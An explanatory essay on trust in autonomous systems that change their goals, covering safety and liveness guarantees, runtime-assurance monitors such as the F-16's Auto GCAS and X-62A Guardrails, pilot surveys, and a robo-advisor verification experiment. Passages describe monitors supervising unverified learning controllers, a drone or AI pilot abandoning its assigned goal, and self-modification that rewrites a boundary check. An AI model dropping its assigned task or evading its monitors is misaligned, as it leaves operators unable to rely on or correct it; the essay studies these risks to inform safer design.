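# Trusted autonomy: what behavioural guarantees do for trust when agents can change their goals

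## What trusted autonomy, a guarantee and a goal are

Trusted autonomy is a field of research on handing risky tasks to systems that act without step-by-step human control, such as drones, driverless vehicles and software agents. Part of the field concerns goal reasoning, an agent's ability to create, choose, change and abandon its own goals while it runs. Engineers want this ability for situations such as when an underwater vehicle out of radio contact finds something unexpected and cannot ask its operator what to do. Goal reasoning also makes the vehicle harder to trust, because the operator depends on a decision that no human made or approved.

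In 2018, researchers who build such agents described an architecture from the US Naval Research Laboratory in which a team of robots picks its own goals but pursues them within proven limits. They wrote that guarantees on how an agent or group pursues its goals will affect how the larger system around it views and trusts it. They also held that trusting an agent that picks its own goals has to include trusting how it picks them. They expected guarantees to affect trust but did not measure anyone's trust, and they did not say whether it would rise or fall or whether the change would be deserved.

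An agent can keep a behavioural guarantee and still fail at its task because it changed its goal. For example, an operator sends a survey drone to photograph a stretch of coast beside a military range, and the drone's maker has proved that it never enters the range. Halfway through, the drone detects smoke inland, adopts the goal of photographing the fire and never returns to the coast. It stays out of the range for the whole flight, as guaranteed, but does not finish the survey.

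### Trust, and what would justify it

Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, define trusted autonomy as the capacity to build teams of people, machines or both whose members make informed, deliberate choices to hand one another risky tasks. They trace the term to Huhns and Buell, who used it in 2002 for agents on the Internet. Under their definition, the delegator must choose freely to delegate and must become vulnerable by doing so. The party receiving the task must be able to evaluate and accept it, so the definition includes a little freedom over goals. They also hold that a machine with no concept of trust can earn confidence in its performance but not trust, though they call this a guiding principle and accept that other researchers use the word more widely.

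The wider use suits questions about guarantees better because it does not require the drone to understand anything. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help the truster achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the truster stands to lose by it. The truster can be a person, an institution, a team or another machine. An agent's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Reliance is the act of delegating to the agent or following it, which an observer can see directly, unlike trust.

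In Lee and See's model, a person's beliefs about automation shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it. Other factors also affect whether they then rely on it. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. An operator with only one drone may launch it despite misgivings. So how often operators launch a drone is only indirect evidence of how much they trust it.

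Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, and give examples of the harm each can do. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential gains from automation.

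They also describe "functional specificity", the degree to which a person's trust attaches to one function of a system rather than to the whole system. A well-calibrated operator would trust the drone highly to stay out of the range and much less to finish the survey. A single overall trust score would average these two levels and describe neither accurately.

### Assurances for certifiers and assurances for users

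Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "hard assurances" for structured evidence on whether a system works to its design specification. Engineers produce this evidence for certification, and users often cannot relate to it. A proof about the drone, for example, might be filed with the aviation authority and never reach the operator. "Soft assurances" are properties or behaviours of the agent meant to affect a user's trust and resulting actions, such as a moving map on the operator's screen that shows the distance to the boundary and the drone's current goal.

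The drone's trustworthiness and the operator's trust in it can change independently. The engineering behind a proof, which is a hard assurance, may make the drone more trustworthy without affecting the operator's trust, because she has never heard of the proof. A reassuring display, which is a soft assurance, may raise her trust without changing the drone. Soft assurances can also lower trust, and a good one sometimes should. For example, if a display shows "current goal: photograph fire", the operator can see that she should stop counting on the survey.

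A hard assurance can plausibly affect the trust of someone who never reads it. Israelsen and Ahmed's typology of trust, adapted from McKnight and colleagues, includes institution-based trust, the belief that regulations are in place that favour a good outcome. An operator who trusts the aviation authority may therefore trust a drone it has certified. But from the certificate she may learn only that the authority approved the drone, not that the approval covered the range and left out the survey. That seems likely to make her trust the drone too much where its goals are concerned.

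Israelsen and Ahmed would rather calibrate what people do than what they report feeling. The relevant behaviours include which tasks a user assigns, whether she accepts the agent's plan or demands a new one, and whether she switches the autonomy off. They cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise self-reported trust without a matching change in behaviour. Abbass and colleagues summarise the same line of work more favourably, saying that continuous feedback on how the aid performed relative to the participants eliminated disuse, in which people neglect an aid that would have done better than they did. The two summaries may concern different experiments. Either way, if people rated a verified drone as more trustworthy on a questionnaire, that would be weak support for the 2018 claim, and a change in what they delegate to it would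 be stronger support.

### If the assumptions hold, the specification holds

A specification is a precise statement of what an agent must always, never or eventually do. A behavioural guarantee is an assurance that the agent will meet its specification as long as stated assumptions hold. It can rest on a proof or on a mechanism that enforces the specification, such as a runtime monitor, which checks the agent's behaviour during operation and blocks anything that would violate the specification. For the drone, the assumptions might be that the satellite position is accurate to five metres, the wind stays below a limit, the motors respond within a tenth of a second and the map of the range is correct.

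Computer scientists sort specifications into safety and liveness properties, a distinction that goes back to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work. Informally, a safety property rules out something bad, such as the drone ever entering the range, and a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as the drone completing the survey. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness its standard formal definition. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

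In their formal version, write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite opening stretch and β for any infinite continuation. A property P is then

- a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any β;
- a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

The first condition means that a violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair it, as when the drone crosses the boundary. The liveness condition means that no finite record can prove a violation, because however long the drone has been away at the fire, it could still come back and finish.

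A monitor can enforce the boundary because there is a last moment at which blocking a command still prevents the violation. An "eventually" requirement has no such moment, and a monitor could satisfy the safety property by grounding the drone permanently. If the operator adds a deadline, such as "the survey is complete within two hours", the requirement has a definite moment of failure and becomes a safety property, but blocking commands will not make the drone finish on time.

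Engineers also prove safety and liveness differently. For safety, they use an invariance argument, which shows that the drone starts outside the range and that each action it can take from outside leaves it outside. For liveness, they need a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of coastal sections left to photograph. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Complete the survey without entering the range" therefore combines a liveness property, completing the survey, with a safety property, staying out of the range, and a maker can prove one and make no claim about the other.

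Write A for the assumptions and S for the specification. The guarantee is "if A, then S", so whenever the drone breaks S, some part of A must have failed. It follows that

P(S is broken) ≤ P(A fails).

This is only an upper bound, because an assumption can fail without causing harm. For example, the satellite position can drift on a day when the drone is far from the range.

Suppose the assumptions all hold on 99.9% of missions, and that missions are independent. The chance of an intrusion on any one mission is then at most 0.1%. Over 1,000 missions, the chance that the assumptions hold every time is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one intrusion is at most about 63%. That limit would fall to 1% if the assumptions failed on only about one mission in 100,000.

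That result depends heavily on the missions failing independently. If a single wrong map caused every failure, the chance of any failure would drop to 0.1%, but all 1,000 missions would then fail together.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) writes that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one in 100 million per hour of operation, and considers this currently impossible to achieve with AI components. If the drone's missions last an hour, a bound of 0.1% is 100,000 times looser.

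Someone has to estimate the 99.9% from receiver data, weather records and past flights, because the proof does not supply it. The proof moves the uncertainty from the drone's behaviour to a list of assumptions, which is progress if the assumptions are easier to check than the behaviour. On Lee and See's definition, trust matters only where there is uncertainty and something to lose. A guarantee therefore leaves fewer situations in which the operator has to trust the drone, but she still has to trust the assumptions and whoever vouches for them.

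Whether to delegate depends on the stakes. Abbass and colleagues model trust as a game in which a truster gets nothing by not delegating, gains G by delegating to a reliable trustee, and loses R if the trustee defects. A truster who maximises expected value should delegate when the probability of a good outcome exceeds R/(G + R).

The drone can fail in two ways, one much worse than the other, so calculating the expected value of delegation requires a separate value for each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a completed survey is worth 1, an abandoned one −0.2 and an intrusion −50. If the chance of intrusion is 2%, delegation has a negative expected value even if the drone completes the survey on every flight without an intrusion. If a guarantee caps that chance at 0.1%, delegation has a positive expected value as long as the drone completes more than about 21% of its surveys.

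So a guarantee on pursuit can make a task worth delegating when it otherwise wouldn't be. This is probably the best argument for the 2018 claim. But the 21% condition is about whether the drone sticks to the survey, and the guarantee about the range is not evidence either way.

### Pursuit, choice and change

The guarantee about the range is an execution guarantee, which covers how the drone pursues a goal but not which goal it pursues. Adding a liveness property does not necessarily help. The maker might prove that the drone eventually completes the survey as long as the survey remains its goal. The drone that flew off to the fire satisfies this property, because the survey did not remain its goal.

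Whether the boundary still holds after the goal changes depends on how the maker secured it. If the flight controller refuses any command that would cross the boundary, whatever the goal, the boundary holds on the trip to the fire just as it does on the survey. If the proof relied on the survey's flight plan, it does not cover the trip.

An execution guarantee can still be enough for some trusters. The range commander wants only that the range stays empty, so the proof covers everything he depends on the drone for. The operator also depends on the drone for things the proof doesn't cover. Whether a guarantee justifies trust therefore depends on who the truster is and what their goals are.

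Sifakis describes the same split inside the agent, between invariant goals, which it must respect continuously, and transient goals, which it pursues until it achieves or abandons them. Invariant goals prevent harm and transient goals ensure progress, but neither kind does both, so an agent has to pursue them together.

The operator lacks a goal-selection guarantee, which specifies the goals the agent may adopt or drop, and when. A good one would be that the drone may drop the survey only if its battery falls below 20% or she orders it to, and must report any change within ten seconds. This is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment. An absolute ban on dropping the survey would be a bad guarantee, because she wants a drone with a failing battery to give up and land.

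Such rules need conditions written in advance, but goal reasoning exists to handle events that nobody foresaw. A short list of permitted reasons gives up much of the benefit of goal reasoning, while a loose condition such as "only for something more important" keeps that benefit but is too vague to prove or monitor.

Sifakis doubts that observing an agent's behaviour can establish how it makes choices. He separates behavioural properties, which can be observed from inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which concern how an agent chooses and plans its goals, and argues that trustworthiness needs both. A drone that flies into the range may not know the rule, or it may know the rule but give something else priority, and its flight path would be the same either way.

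This does not rule out guarantees about goal selection. If the drone stores its current goal and its reasons for changing it in a form that engineers can read, the goal is part of the drone's state and a specification can refer to it. Sifakis allows for this, since he thinks cognitive properties apply to agents whose architecture makes their goals, norms and values accessible. Neural networks are harder because, by his account, engineers can validate them only by testing, which can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none.

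A guarantee can also cover the process by which the agent changes. The proofs about the drone's pursuit and its choices concern the program that the maker analysed, so they assume that the drone is still running it. An update, further training or self-modification can make that assumption false. In self-modification, an agent changes its own program, possibly including the part that sets its goals. A guarantee on change might be that no new version flies until the maker has repeated the proofs, and that the drone cannot write to the memory that holds its boundary check. Without such a control, a drone that has rewritten its flight software may still behave well, but A has certainly failed, so the bound on the chance of an intrusion is 100%, however accurate the satellite position is.

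## A fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance and its pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of the jet when a crash is imminent, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014.

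Auto GCAS has one unchanging goal, to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Its pilots rely on it only for that, so they don't face the problem of the drone operator whose drone interrupts a survey to respond to a fire.

### From a dive to a recovery

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit warned him to pull up, and his instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, but the student did not respond. At about the time of the third call, the jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above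 the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory explains that the system takes the jet's position from satellite navigation and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored terrain database. It combines these with data on the aircraft's performance to predict whether a recovery would still clear the terrain. It intervenes only at the last moment, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the jet is out of danger. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the whole system off.

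### Why avoiding collisions comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, set out in order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities because the aircraft is almost never about to hit the ground. On nearly every flight, the system should do nothing. An unnecessary 5 g pull-up could happen on any flight, and it could injure a pilot or spoil an attack.

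Pilots can also switch the system off. In an invented example, a cautious version saves 99.5% of the pilots who need it while it is on, and a version that waits longer saves 98%. If unwanted pull-ups lead one pilot in twenty to switch the cautious version off, it saves only about 94.5% of those who need it. The designers still needed the requirement to avoid collisions, because a system that never acted would cause no harm or interference.

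To find out how long the system should wait, test pilots flew towards terrain and began a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify recoveries they had started earlier or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the jet's best possible recovery would still clear the ground. Earlier projects had defined nuisance by height above the ground instead of time.

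Auto GCAS has to act within that interval, so errors in the position, the map and the predicted path have to fit within it too. The student pilot's jet lost over 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, or more than 900 feet per second. At that speed, a map that shows a ridge 90 feet too low uses up about a tenth of a second of the interval. If the errors are larger than the interval, the system will either annoy some pilots or fail to prevent some crashes, and under the ranking, failing to prevent crashes is preferred. This is probably one reason the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of such historical accidents rather than all of them.

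### What the flight tests and the saves establish

The published evidence for Auto GCAS comes mainly from flying it, and much less from proof. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command. If each pull-up had a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures would be

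(1 − p)¹⁶⁷⁰.

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.18%, so the tests support a failure rate of no more than about one in 560.

Commercial aviation demands far more for its worst failures, which Hobbs and colleagues put at no more than one in a billion flight hours. By the same reasoning, a maker would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate by flying alone. Auto GCAS can manage with less because it is a backup, and a crash requires the pilot to fail first:

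P(crash) = P(pilot fails) × P(recovery fails, given that the pilot has failed).

If pilots would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 flights (again an invented figure), a recovery system that failed one time in 560 would reduce this to one in 56 million. This holds only if real emergencies resemble the tests, in which an alert test pilot flew a planned dive. The calculation also doesn't apply to unnecessary pull-ups, which can happen even when the pilot hasn't failed.

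The guarantee also assumes that the satellite position and terrain map are accurate, the jet can still fly, and the system is on. An F-16 of the Texas Air National Guard crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a suspected bird strike that reportedly knocked out its engine, according to Republic World's *US F-16 Fighting Falcon Crashes In Michigan*. The pilot ejected and survived. A pull-up cannot save a jet without power, so this crash is not evidence that Auto GCAS failed. The system also does not detect other aircraft, and the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions.

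As of August 2026, Lockheed Martin's undated web page credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and may be older. DefenceTalk reported an official forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. Lockheed Martin's count of people saved already exceeds that forecast.

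Neither organisation reports, alongside its count of saves, how many equipped F-16s hit the ground anyway, so the counts don't give a success rate. Twelve saves would fit the 98% target if there were no failures, but with twelve failures the system would have worked only half the time. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system. The Arizona student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself, so investigators have to judge whether he would have woken in time without help. That seems unlikely at that height and speed.

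The software has also changed since the original tests. In 2016 the squadron that had tested it was still flight-testing fixes to problems found in the field, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A decade later the Air Force was still upgrading it, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The 1,670 pull-ups are direct evidence about the version that performed them, and about later versions only to the extent that the changes did not alter its behaviour.

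### A monitor and a backup around any controller

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor supervises an unverified primary controller and a backup takes over when necessary. Here the primary controller is the human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the pilot as the "black box" and the safeguard, which contains no machine learning, as the transparent part.

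The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is the best-known version of this design. It can switch control from an unverified advanced controller to a baseline controller to keep a system safe (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*). In the classic version, the baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.

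The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no amount of braking can now stop it from doing so. If the car is at distance d from the wall, moves at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most a, it can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

The states that satisfy this condition are the safe ones, and the monitor must start the braking before the car leaves them.

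An aircraft rarely has such a neat formula, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre instead. Write φ(t; x) for the state that the aircraft would reach if the backup flew it for t seconds from state x. Then x is safe if

- φ(t; x) stays within the limits for every t from 0 to T; and
- φ(T; x) is a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft within the limits indefinitely, for example by flying in a level circle.

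Suppose the aircraft starts in a safe state. The monitor allows the primary controller's next command only if it leads to another safe state. Otherwise the backup takes over in the current safe state, from which its manoeuvre is known to work. Either way the aircraft remains safe, and the same reasoning applies at every later step of the flight. The same kind of invariance argument could be used to keep the survey drone out of the military range.

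The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so runtime assurance can allow a learning controller to fly. A neural network may be too complex to verify, and retraining can change all of its behaviour, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller. For the same reason, the safeguard still works when the primary controller changes its goal. Auto GCAS didn't need information about what the pilot was trying to do. It made its first save during a strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Arizona save during a training turn.

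Mehmood and colleagues prove that runtime checks can also replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid colliding with each other, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. Software engineers now apply a similar idea to language-model agents, using monitors that check the agents' actions against written rules.

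The proof applies to a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from that model. Long simulations are also more sensitive to measurement noise. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the primary controller.

### A learning pilot on the X-62A

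The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, to test such systems in the air. Engineers tried a newer kind of safeguard on it in September 2024, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report. Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the backup. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

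The weight λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe states, so the pilot keeps some control for most of the approach to a limit. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn.

A human pilot flew the jet in all 14 tests, over five flights, and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them. Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails met its constraints in every test, but the measured load went outside their set range of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. This happened because their simplified model of the jet assumes that the load cannot overshoot the commanded value, and in the real jet it did. An overshoot of that size matters little here, but the same modelling error could matter a great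 deal near the ground.

AI agents have also flown the X-62A. In May 2024, one flew Frank Kendall, then the Air Force Secretary, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). In the latest published tests, in April 2026, an agent used data from a working sensor to make 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). A parallel programme integrated another company's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The jet is partway through an upgrade that will add a radar and more computing power.

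A human safety pilot is aboard every test flight, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. This reverses the roles in Auto GCAS, since the machine is now the unverified controller and a person is one of the backups. Kendall visibly relied on the whole arrangement, so his flight is weak evidence of his trust in the agent alone. The Air Force has since moved on to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026), the US military's advanced research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16 under human supervision.

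As with the survey drone, these limits do not stop an agent from changing its goal. It could abandon its assigned target and chase another jet without breaking any limit on altitude, position or g-force.

### Why pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues studied trust in Auto GCAS among 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots answered an online survey and then gave interviews of about 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers transcribed and searched for common themes.

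Pilots trusted Auto GCAS most of all because it avoided false alarms. They wanted it not to interfere until it had to act, and then to act decisively, using much of the jet's available performance. They also trusted it because it was reliable in tests and because its manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, is consistent with how pilots train and fly. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as an activation approaches, which helped pilots anticipate what the system would do. Lyons and colleagues also recommend letting users see the system in action, for example during training.

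The researchers also worry about overtrust. A pilot who believes that Auto GCAS will always save him may fly more aggressively, and the chevrons might make this easier by showing how close he can get to the ground. They raise this possibility as a subject for future research. A pilot with well-calibrated trust would rely on the system if he blacked out and would otherwise fly as if it weren't there.

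The interviews are good evidence of what the test pilots considered important, but they covered only 15 people and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. Test pilots also see far more activations than most pilots. And some of the researchers worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, which helped develop the system, so pilots may have been reluctant to criticise it to them.

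A later online survey covered 142 operational fighter pilots, of whom only about 12%, or around 17, had experienced an activation. The other 125 or so had to base their trust on training, on what they had heard and on the system's record of not interfering with their flying. The survey linked trust to characteristics of the pilot, to what the pilot had learned about the system and to the situation. In a separate field study, operational F-16 pilots told interviewers that their trust drew on accounts of lives saved, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. Their trust was well calibrated if they were right about the faults, but if they were wrong, blaming hardware would have kept them from lowering their trust when they should have.

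These studies suggest that pilots' trust followed their own experience and that of others, and depended heavily on the system not interfering. Avoiding false alarms is a specification, roughly "never pull up before the pilot would accept it". The pilots' trust therefore depended on how the system behaved within limits, which fits the 2018 claim that guarantees on pursuit affect trust. But the pilots mostly described seeing the behaviour or hearing about it, and hardly mentioned formal assurance of it.

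Field interviews can't isolate the effect of a guarantee, because pilots encountered the test results, the familiar manoeuvre, the display and the stories of saves together. Researchers could at least measure reliance by counting how often pilots switch the system off. To isolate the guarantee's effect, they would need to run an experiment and tell only some participants about the guarantee, as researchers have done with laypeople and a robo-advisor. With pilots, they might give two squadrons the same system and tell only one about the 1,670 pull-ups.

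## A robo-advisor presented as formally verified

Computer scientists often assume that proving something about a system will make people trust it more. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) presents formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, as a way to provide guarantees and so increase trust. The evidence from fighter pilots can't settle whether this is true, because their trust grew out of experience and stories of saves. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by telling only some people that investment software had been formally verified. Those who read about the proof trusted the software no more than those who didn't.

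### An imaginary inheritance

The software was a robo-advisor, a program that asks clients about their finances and their attitude to risk and then invests for them. In the experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and were using an online bank to invest some of it. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four advisors:

- FinBot, an AI system, with no information about its quality;
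- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars;
- FinBot with a formal proof that it works correctly;
- Holger Müller, a trained banker.

Every participant went through a simulated interview, saw the same mix of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies, and entered an amount to invest. After rating their trust, they learned that five years had passed and that the advisor had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. An investment of €100,000 would have grown to about €161,000 or fallen to about €86,000.

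FinBot did not exist and neither did its proof, but Tausch and colleagues describe what such a proof could establish. Write x for a client's answers and f(x) for the portfolio that the advisor recommends. One useful specification is:

for every x, if the client is risk-averse, then f(x) is low-risk.

Testers can check this for particular clients. A verification program treats the specification as a logical formula and either shows that it holds for every possible set of answers or finds a set for which it fails.

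This is an execution guarantee. It doesn't promise the client a profit, and it would still hold if the advisor's goal changed. If the bank told FinBot to maximise commission instead of the client's returns, FinBot could sell a cautious client low-risk funds with high fees and still meet the specification. The experiment included no such change, so it measured trust in an advisor whose goal seemed fixed.

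### A clearer picture of the advisor, but no more trust

Before they heard how the investment had turned out, participants gave these answers:

| Advisor | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
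| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust differed little between the three versions of FinBot, and differences this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The published means and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the proof, compared with no assurance, from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.10 on a five-point scale. So if the proof raised trust in this setting, it probably did so by no more than about a tenth of a point. Ratings of mistrust and dependability also barely differed.

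The proof did affect how well people felt they understood FinBot. The verified group scored clearly higher than the group with no assurance (p < 0.001) on statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". But nobody tested whether they actually understood it better. The group with no assurance also read less about FinBot, so extra text of any kind might have had a similar effect.

It isn't clear that verification changed how much people gave FinBot to invest. Neither of the tests run by Tausch and colleagues found a significant difference in the amounts given to its three versions (p = 0.54 for the means and p = 0.42 for a test based on ranks). The verified FinBot received about €4,300 more on average than the one with no assurance, but individual amounts varied so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about €3,200 less to €11,900 more. Even so, Tausch and colleagues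 ask in their title whether verification is irrelevant for trust "yet decisive for investment behavior", and in their discussion they try to explain why behaviour changed when trust did not.

The €15,000 gap between the medians may overstate the difference, because people favoured round numbers and €50,000 was the most common choice overall. When many people choose the same amount, a few moving past it can shift the median a long way. Both extremes were also more common in the verified group, which doesn't suggest a general increase. In that group 12.8% invested everything, against 9.3% of those with no assurance, and 7.5% invested nothing, against 5.4%. Each difference amounts to only a handful of people.

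Tausch and colleagues report one significant difference in investment, between the human and the three versions of FinBot combined. However, the reported test has 255 degrees of freedom, which fits the 257 people who had either the human or the FinBot with no assurance. The result therefore probably supports only that narrower comparison.

### When the investment lost money

News of the outcome affected trust far more than the proof did. People who heard about a gain trusted their advisor 1.25 standard deviations more than people who heard about a loss. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 89% of the gain group would have trusted their advisor more than the average person in the loss group did. Ratings of dependability, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

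Tausch and colleagues predicted that a loss would reduce trust most in a verified advisor, because the proof would have raised expectations, but they found little sign of this. The fall in trust varied across the four advisors (p = 0.038), but no two advisors differed significantly when compared directly. If anything, the human advisor, who started with the most trust, seems to have lost the most. Mistrust and dependability showed no such variation.

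Tausch and colleagues consider the strong reaction to gains and losses a problem, since these depend on much besides an advisor's quality. That seems right for the risk specification, which a modest loss does not violate. But participants read that both the market and the investment strategy had caused the result, so a loss was some evidence against the advisor. The verified group had also read that FinBot "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver", and a client could reasonably assume that those results included a profit.

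### Why a proof might leave trust unchanged

Tausch and colleagues think people most likely did not notice the information about the proof or did not use it. Few laypeople know what formal verification is, and the study did not explain it at length. A client who can't assess a proof has to take the bank's word for it, and the bank is selling the advisor. A small response therefore seems sensible, since a bank could print the same claim without a proof and its clients would see no difference.

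They also suggest, drawing on research on website seals, that assurances stop helping once people already trust a system enough. Average trust was about 3 out of 5, so ratings could have gone much higher, and any limit would have to be on how much trust a label can add. People seem willing to rely on AI systems without any guarantee. The group with no assurance handed over about half of the inheritance on average. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants said after a short trial that they would accept its summaries and reports without checking them.

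Caveats in the experiment's wording may have lowered trust and cancelled out part of the assurances' effect. The certified group read that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functions correctly, and the verified group read that the proof did not ensure "standards and appropriate processes" in its work. The group with no assurance read no such caveat, so the experiment measured the combined effect of each assurance and its caveat.

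The caveats are still defensible, because without them the proof might have increased trust partly by misleading people. Tausch and colleagues recount a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal that covered an online shop's business practices raised shoppers' expectations of its products.

The questionnaire measured trust in the advisor as a whole, with items such as "I can depend on [the advisor]", so it could have missed a rise in trust limited to how FinBot handles risk.

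The money was also imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by trusting a bad advisor, which is a serious limitation for a study of trust. Their answers still had some meaning, since trust explained about 24% of the variation in how much people invested, and news of gains and losses had large effects. Tausch and colleagues plan a follow-up with incentives and a longer explanation of verification.

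Tausch and colleagues conclude that developers should pay for formal verification only when its benefit is very clear, and should then explain it in terms users can understand. That follows if the purpose of a proof is to win over end-users, but a proof can also protect clients who have never heard of it. The researchers also point out that a professional buying a robo-advisor for a bank might know enough to give the proof more weight.

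### Certificates sometimes raise trust

An earlier online experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals for AI systems generally did not affect trust, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood verification seals the least of the kinds they considered, but wanted verification the most. Wischnewski worked on both experiments, so they are not fully independent.

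Scharowski et al. (2023) found clearer benefits from certificates. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, they interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and concluded that labels can communicate an AI system's trustworthiness effectively. The labels did most to ease worries about data, such as privacy, and were less suited to worries about performance. A proof would be more useful for worries about performance, if people could understand it.

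de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which a "Trustworthy AI" label raised both trust and people's stated intention to use a system. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The first experiment used a sample of 128 people found through social media and direct messages, after the researchers had excluded 38 others who failed an attention check. The label itself might also have prompted people to report more trust, since it described the system as trustworthy shortly before a questionnaire asked whether they trusted it.

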